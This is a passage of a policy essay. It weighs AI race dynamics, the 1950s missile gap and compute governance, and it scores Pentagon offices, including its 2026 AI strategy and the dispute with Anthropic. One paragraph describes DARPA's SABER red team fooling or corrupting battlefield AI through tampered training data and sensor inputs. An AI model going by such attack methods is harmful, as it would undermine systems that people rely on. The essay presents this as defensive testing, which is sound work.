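In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

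A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

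| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less hostility (*e*) between teams makes the race safer. Among five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The main reason to worry about a pacing benchmark is that it raises *e*, because it counts a rival's success as a failure however carefully the rival behaves.

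Less intuitively, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full hostility (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

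But knowing a rival's progress can be safer than knowing only one's own. If μ is 1, so that cutting corners matters more, and the hostility between two teams is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. Whether it is dangerous to publish comparisons with China therefore depends partly on how hostile the two sides are.

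The model is much simpler than a real race. In the model, capability is a matter of luck, so no team can invest to pull ahead. All teams are equally hostile, only the winner's precautions matter, and nobody can negotiate. The teams also represent developers, which a government office can influence but usually doesn't run. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public rankings of AI models have since made that case much less realistic.

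### The missile gap

In both models, whatever one side knows about the other is true. In the late 1950s, much of what American officials thought they knew about Soviet missiles was wrong.

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviets would have up to 10 operational missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It forecast 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first 10.

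Later estimates were lower but still far too high. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a history by two CIA analysts, who set the estimate drafted in late 1959 beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Most agencies' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
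| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

There was a gap, but by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, it was in America's favour.

Soviet secrecy and bluff explain part of the error. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles. Self-interest also contributed. In the 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted 700 for mid-1963. The Army and Navy predicted 200, more than twice the real number. Bird and Bird write that the services believed such projections would affect their shares of the defence budget and took positions consistent with that belief.

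Some senators were suspicious when the estimates fell. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the agency also had better evidence, but he still faced hours of hostile questions.

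By then the apparent Soviet success had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had not understood during the 1960 election campaign that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates. In a 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, he said the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and another 656 on Polaris submarines. The missile gap was only one cause of this buildup. McNamara said in the same speech that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case", a habit that favours building more even when nobody is protecting a budget.

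Satellite photographs settled the question of how large the Soviet missile force was. In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate from September 1961, lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50. The new estimate's forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91.

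The same estimate confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could hit NATO targets in Europe. So American analysts had been about right on the threat to Europe, but their figures for the contest in intercontinental missiles were badly wrong.

This is one case, and it is famous because the error was so large. Analysts can also underestimate a rival. According to the 1961 estimate, the Soviets apparently wanted more shorter-range missiles than analysts had supposed. AI may be even harder to measure, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not the ability of the model inside it.

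### Could a lead buy time for safety?

The missile gap is also an argument for comparisons, because better measurement ended it. An office that tracks Chinese models accurately might calm officials who would otherwise assume the worst. Such an office passes the test if its leaders answer for the accuracy of their estimates rather than for America's position, because it then has no pacing benchmark.

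A more ambitious defence is that a secure lead allows time for safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* offers some support for this, finding that once everyone's capability is known, a leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* can maintain total safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a few months' technical lead could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

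*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that leads in AI don't last. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on one public ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

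The article's explanation is that the technology spreads in several ways at once. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years. Developers released nearly two-thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change jobs. The article argues that export controls on chips pushed Chinese developers to get more out of the hardware they had.

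These figures probably overstate the convergence, because a test can't show much of a gap once the best models on both sides score near the top. A short lead could also be valuable at the right moment, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts that its value depends on what a temporary advantage makes possible.

A bigger weakness in the argument for a lead is that a lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to make time for safety work. An office whose success depends on the size of the lead has a reason to keep all of it, since every month of extra testing makes its results look worse. A useful question for such an office is therefore what it would do with a comfortable lead: which tests it would run, how long it would wait, and who would order the delay. An office deserves a 0 rather than a −1 if it has published a plan to use part of its lead this way and its leaders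 answer for carrying it out.

### The case for a deal

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that the United States can keep powerful AI to itself. They think chip controls have slowed China but only delayed its development of very powerful AI. They want America, even as it competes, to reassure Beijing that it has no plan to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, and to negotiate guardrails that keep either country's systems from causing a catastrophe. Each side would need to verify the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

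They also recommend security work that helps everyone, such as patching open-source software on a large scale. A defensive office could begin this work without waiting for a treaty.

Even cooperation limited to safety has dangers. RAND notes that methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable. Training a model on human ratings, for instance, can make it polite or make it follow a party line, and a test of hacking ability can be used to train a model to hack. The United States shared the technology behind electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or rogue launch less likely. But it refused to share it with Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND suggests starting with safer subjects such as incident reporting, on which China already has rules and experience.

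The case for a deal and the case for a lead both depend on facts about China. A deal is worth little if China would break it, and racing is hard to justify if China isn't racing.

### How far behind is China, and is it racing?

In April 2025, Brundage and Werner wrote that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones months later. That is still a fair description in December 2026. The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by months. These comparisons cover only released models, so the gap between the best internal models could be larger or smaller.

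China's intentions are harder to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that outsiders can't see Beijing's internal debates, so they have to infer its intentions from speeches and rule changes.

Some of President Xi Jinping's speeches sound as if China is in a race. In 2018 he called on the country to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to master advanced chips and basic software. But the official account of the 2025 meeting also stressed practical applications and orderly development, and Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China's rules are also mixed. In 2023 it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, which helped its developers move faster, but it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

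This evidence shows that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI and to depend less on foreign technology. It is much weaker evidence of a sprint towards superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues also doubted. An office that justifies its pacing benchmark by pointing to a Chinese race should therefore be able to say which race it means, because putting AI into factories is not evidence that China is about to build a superintelligence.

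China's intentions may also depend on what America does. Brundage and Werner thought in 2025 that Beijing did not quite regard AI as a matter of the party's survival and had not fully mobilised its industry. They warned that if American policy changed Beijing's mind, China might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. It could also build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts, as much power as several large nuclear reactors produce, much faster than the United States could.

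## Third test: what control does the office have over frontier computing power?

Governments can control computing power, or compute, more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy in seconds without the owner noticing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute a good place for governments to intervene, and they name four properties of compute that help.

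Large amounts of computing power are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, finds these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of the institute's estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The institute has more trouble finding sites below about 100 megawatts.

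Compute is also excludable, since a seller can refuse to sell chips, and quantifiable, since anyone who knows the type and number of chips can estimate what they can do. Finally, few firms make it. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories still produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

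*The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that officials keep returning to compute because chips suit the export controls they already know how to enforce, and because a single number for compute seems to capture how advanced a model is. This is a fair criticism of treating compute as all that matters in AI, but it applies less to a test of an office's powers, because the power to inspect and license chips is real whatever the reason for it.

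### Six forms of control

"Control" over compute can mean several things, and they have different effects on the race.

| Form of control | What the office does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Runs its own machines | Operator |
| Buying | Rents time on a company's machines | Operator |
| Allocating | Decides who gets computing time | Operator if the time is its own to give; gatekeeper if it decides who may use other people's machines |
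| Licensing | Permits a sale or use, often with conditions | Gatekeeper |
| Denying | Refuses or withdraws permission | Gatekeeper |
| Inspecting | Checks what others do with their chips | Gatekeeper |

Renting computing power counts as much as owning it, because the leading developers mostly rent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. An office could also train a large model without owning any chips.

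An office that conducts inspections is a gatekeeper only if it can require them. Testing a finished model may show what the model can do, but it gives the office no control over the chips used to train the next one.

Some stronger forms of gatekeeping are still largely proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, and systems that would let a risky training run go ahead only if several parties agreed. They found in 2024 that some ideas for governing compute were being piloted while others needed fundamental research. An office that promises to use such tools should get no credit until the tools work.

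### How much a cluster can train

The amount of computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

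Take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, using a 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations

Utilisation of 30% would give about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 50% nearly 9 × 10²⁶. The cluster could train for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that waited could use better chips and methods. Nine months would give about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip draws roughly 1.7 kilowatts with everything included, so the cluster would need about 170 megawatts, a fifth of the city of San Diego's average use.

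The example is about 33 times as large as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It is also larger than the biggest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The real record in late 2026 is probably higher, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers often don't publish enough to support an estimate.

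The largest private clusters could go further. Epoch AI measures them in *H100 equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The example comes to about 230,000. The last two columns below apply the same 40% utilisation to Epoch AI's figures for late 2026.

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Days to match the example |
|---|---|---|---|
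| Example (100,000 B200s) | 230,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁷ | 90 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 27 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 27 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 25 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 20 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 14 |

These are upper limits, reached only if the whole site is used for one training run. Colossus 2, for instance, has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

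The example is also about the size of Solstice, a planned government machine with 100,000 chips of the same generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. A machine of that size would have been among the world's leading machines in early 2025, but it has less than a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Government and university laboratories ran many of the leading machines until fairly recently, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private industry had since outpaced them. According to Epoch AI, the private share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with private capacity growing 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. By the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute. An American office is therefore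 unlikely to shape the race by owning most of the machines. It has more influence through rules for the companies that own them, or through its purchases from them.

### Why this score means little alone

An operator needs to keep its machines in use because idle chips are hard to justify at a budget hearing, and developers who want to train large models are the obvious customers. It also has reason to ask for more chips, because its machines soon fall behind. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a machine that matches today's record will have less than a third of the record capacity in a year. If the operator also has a pacing benchmark, it could request a replacement before the first machine is fully in use.

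The same machine could be very useful for safety research. Reserving a tenth of the example cluster for a year would provide about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times what was used to train GPT-4. Outside researchers could then test safety methods on large models without depending on a developer's goodwill. But reserved time is easy to take back when someone more powerful wants the chips, so a written rule should guarantee the researchers' share.

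Gatekeepers can slow others down, but may choose to slow only a rival. An export office might refuse every shipment of advanced chips to China and require nothing of American developers. This could leave the race between American companies just as fast, or even speed it up if the refused chips go to them instead. So it matters whose compute a gatekeeper can stop. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute can concentrate power and expose commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and building in procedural safeguards, which would make it harder for an office to use its licences to help a favoured company.

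An office with no control over compute can't use it to speed up the AI race or to hold anyone back. CISA, for example, scores 0 here despite its clear defensive mission, because it has no power over the chips that train or run frontier models.

### How far better algorithms weaken the lever

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged from the start that progress in algorithms would weaken control over compute. Better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this number falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how many B200 chips a 90-day run would then need to match the ability the example cluster could produce today.

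| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 |

A gatekeeper that watches only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would lose sight of today's frontier abilities in a little over two years at the slowest rate, and in under seven months at the fastest. The range is wide because the measurements are poor. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

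The gatekeeper probably couldn't stop this erosion by restricting compute for research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that caps would need support from other measures, such as laws.

But the companies with the most chips can use better algorithms too. A company with 100,000 chips can still train a stronger model than one with 1,000 if both know the same methods. Control over compute therefore continues to affect who reaches new abilities first, even after it can no longer keep a particular ability out of reach. The delay before others catch up can give defenders a useful head start.

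### What happens after training

Compute also matters after a model is trained. Running a model is called *inference*, and using more compute at this stage can produce better results by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that extra inference can, within limits, let smaller models match larger ones. This narrows the gap between the frontier and models that anyone can download.

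*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a limit on training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one and keeps much of its ability. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A licence requirement that applied only to very large training runs would not cover either of these, or specialised systems that need little compute, including some military ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds broad agreement in recent work that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

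Heavy use of inference might give gatekeepers something new to control. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy use could push users towards cloud companies, which governments could require to verify their customers' identities. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that a government already monitors. This control may not last, since according to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

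Dangerous models that already exist are the hardest case. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the largest openly released models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once copies spread, a gatekeeper would have to watch small clusters everywhere, so Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent dangerous models from being trained.

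Chips can also evade controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggled hardware can leave traces in trade records, which a stolen algorithm would not. Military data centres may be harder to check because, as Barnett points out, governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips inside.

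Control over compute is still a strong check on the largest new training runs, but a weak one on small models and copies of existing models. A score can go out of date even if the gatekeeper's legal powers stay the same, so a scorer should review it at least once a year.

### The scoring rule and the records behind it

Using commercial AI models should not by itself make an office an operator, so the rule needs a minimum size. A reasonable threshold is enough dedicated computing capacity to do a tenth of the computation in the largest known training run within 90 days, whether the office uses that capacity to train models or to run them. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold is about 7,000 B200 chips, and it should rise when a larger run becomes known.

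- **+1**: the office can deny, license or inspect other people's use of frontier compute, and does not operate such compute itself.
- **0**: the office has no control over frontier compute, is both a gatekeeper and an operator, or is an operator with a binding rule that reserves a fixed share of its capacity for safety research.
- **−1**: the office owns or buys frontier compute for its own use, without such a rule.

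A gatekeeper that acts only against China still gets +1, but the scorer should note next to the score whose compute the office can stop.

Procurement notices are the best source of evidence on operators. If a contract gives the type and number of chips, anyone can repeat the calculation above. A contract for rented computing time may give chip-hours instead. Signed contracts and paid invoices are grade A evidence. A press release about a future machine is grade C, since the money may never arrive. Secret purchases won't appear in public notices, though a large new building and its power supply may still be visible.

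Allocation rules show who uses an operator's machines. The useful details are who may apply, what share of the time goes to each purpose, and who can override an allocation decision. A published rule is grade B evidence, while usage records showing that safety researchers received their share are grade A.

For a gatekeeper, the scorer should first check whether the statute or regulation that grants its licensing authority covers sales abroad, domestic computing or both. The scorer should then look for a record of refusals, inspections and penalties, because an office that has approved every application may have the legal power to refuse but lack the staff or political support to do so.

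## Applying the tests to the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main tasking document for AI is a six-page memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders every part of the Pentagon to help achieve "Military AI Dominance". The work starts with seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader:

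| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technologists try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better AI-enabled simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours rather than years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence by "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed postures |
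| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying AI agents for office work |

Each project had six months to show something to its future users. The armed services, combatant commands and defence agencies also each had 30 days to pick at least three more projects. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's central AI work, ranks all these projects by speed and impact. This is a fielding mission under the first test, because none of the seven projects exists mainly to prevent harm from AI.

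On the second test, the memo sets a pacing benchmark, although it never names China. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race against adversaries "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He also orders the office to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and impact figures. None of these measures counts failures or harm, so they work like the large reward for deployment in the multitask model.

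The memo also instructs officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth may mean the alignment of AI systems with human intentions, or just agreement among officials. Either way, he has settled the trade-off before anyone has looked at a particular system.

All this probably speeds up military AI more than it speeds up the most capable general models. The Chief Digital and AI Office's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years, while private investors, according to the memo, are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI. Developers would therefore build stronger models even without the Pentagon's money. The Pentagon influences developers more through the terms it sets as a customer.

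### Testing as a "blocker"

One of those terms is that the military should be using a developer's newest model within 30 days of its public release. Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He is right that old models can be worse, and a month does not rule out testing. Court records from the Anthropic dispute show that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluated each new version of the company's model, Claude, before approving it for operations. But the rule sets a deadline for that testing whether or not the testers have found a problem.

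The memo also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. Other blockers include contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on military networks). Some of this is surely slow paperwork that protects nobody, but a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Officials are to treat the risks "as if we were at war". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and is one of the two officials who receive the monthly reports on speed.

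The board can't waive tests that Congress has made compulsory, so it matters whether a safeguard is in law or only in policy. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a policy. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

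The same act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, but on a much slower schedule. A team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office has until June 2027 to write the framework and until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. A developer that released a model every four months could put about six into service between Hegseth's memo and the January 2028 deadline. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that "major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year, excluding any used only for research and testing. A very powerful model that only a few specialists use could therefore be exempt from the compulsory assessment.

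The team's leadership is another weakness, because the office that has to get models into service within 30 days also leads the team that will decide how to judge them. Congress required the team to include other officials, such as the services' acquisition chiefs, but most of them are also responsible for delivering equipment.

### The operational test office

The Pentagon has an older and more independent tester. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services judged their own weapons too leniently. The office oversees tests under realistic combat conditions and reports the results to the defense secretary and to Congress. By law, a major weapons programme can't go beyond limited early production until it has completed this testing.

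That is a defensive mission under the first test, because the office looks for dangerous failures before troops depend on a weapon. Its measure of success also doesn't depend on a rival. A report is just as useful if it finds that a new system does not work. Testers study Chinese weapons to make their trials realistic, which is a threat assessment.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The Pentagon said the office had duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, since the services run their own test agencies. But those agencies belong to the organisations that want the weapons, which is why Congress created the office.

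The cut came about seven months before the memo ordering the whole Pentagon to field AI faster, so half the staff now have to cover a growing number of systems. They also have weaker legal powers over software, because the limit on production was designed for aircraft, ships and missiles, and a chatbot on GenAI.mil is not a major weapons programme. Like CISA, the office has a clear defensive mandate but too little capacity to carry it out everywhere.

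### DARPA and one of its programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research by universities and companies and has no laboratories of its own. Reforms in January 2026 placed the Pentagon's innovation offices under Michael as the single chief technology officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that DARPA's assigned focus is "military-unique technology development". This is an order to build capability, so DARPA as a whole scores −1 on tasking. Its traditional purpose is to create technological surprises for rivals and prevent them from surprising the United States. This combines gaining a lead with avoiding harm, so DARPA scores 0 on the second test.

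A safety researcher would work with a particular programme, though, and DARPA's programmes have their own goals, managers and budgets. One of them, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in its own side's AI-enabled battlefield systems by trying to fool or corrupt them, for example by tampering with training data or with what their sensors detect. SABER scores +1 on tasking because it exists to find failures in AI systems, and its managers are not responsible for how many systems the Pentagon deploys.

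The same techniques would work against a rival's AI, so SABER is another example of work that serves both attack and defence. A partner should ask who receives the red team's findings, and whether anyone has to fix the weaknesses before a system enters service. DARPA programmes usually last only a few years, so joint work with SABER would have to produce something useful quickly or move to a longer-lived organisation.

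### A committee on artificial general intelligence

The Pentagon body whose subject is closest to the concerns of AI safety is the AI Futures Steering Committee. Its charter, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lists six duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting, governing and reducing the risks of systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI.
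- Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI.
- Assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
- Analyse how advanced AI would affect military operations and commanders.
- Develop a strategy for "risk-informed adoption", with guardrails against misuse and ways for people to override AI.
- Study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defences against it.

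The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the armed services' second-ranking officers sit on it, so its members could change policy across the Pentagon. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who could produce a report that meets the legal requirement but postpones the difficult questions.

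As of 30 June 2026, no public sign had been found that the Pentagon had set up the committee, which was due by 1 April, or that it had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one doesn't prove neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans and suggested areas of focus related to competition with China. Attention from Congress could keep the committee going, but it could also lead the committee to measure its progress against China's, a benchmark its charter lacks. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part that the Pentagon has to publish, and the committee's authority ends in December 2027.

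The committee has both missions, but its defensive mission has no funding and no power to stop a deployment, so it scores −1 on tasking under the scoring rule. That is harsh for a planning body that deploys nothing itself, and a small staff with the power to delay a deployment would raise the score to 0. The committee scores 0 on the second test because its charter neither sets a target for beating a rival nor holds its leaders accountable for avoiding harm.

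The 2027 defence authorization act could change several of these scores. It had apparently not become law by November 2026, when *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cited it by its Senate bill number. The summer's House and Senate drafts include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Such reports would give officials a safety figure to compare with the usage figures. The House draft would also require procedures that identify which commander is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force.

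*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a more ambitious proposal from a North Carolina congressman, would give the Chief Digital and AI Office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". Its staff would run crisis exercises, plan the government's response to emergencies and find ways to protect advanced models from theft. They would also track China's progress, look for ways to keep America ahead, and assess the value of a Pentagon project to build AGI in a secure environment. Much of the defensive work could appeal to a safety group, but that work would belong to an office whose leaders are accountable for speed.

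### The Pentagon's computing power

The memo promises "substantial resources" for more computing power, from data centres to devices in the field, but gives no sum, number of chips or completion date. The Pentagon will also draw on private investment and on the Genesis Mission's computing platform.

Without figures, nobody can compare these plans with the operator threshold of about 7,000 B200 chips, so the Chief Digital and AI Office and Michael's office score 0 for now. One contract for dedicated capacity could quickly lower either score to −1, because that many chips need only about 12 megawatts, a small data centre by current standards.

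Neither office is a gatekeeper. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a company's models and, as it showed in 2026, try to keep other contractors from using them in its systems. But this power covers the Pentagon's suppliers, not the chips used to train models.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The January memo then required similar wording in every AI contract within 180 days.

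Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February. He nevertheless gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

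Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military use, because elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not company executives, answer for military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Michael added that a commander has to know that a tool will work. He wrote that Anthropic could alter its models' guardrails, and he cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He also said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its bans if officials called for permission in real time, which would be hard to rely on in combat. The America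 First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that the company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

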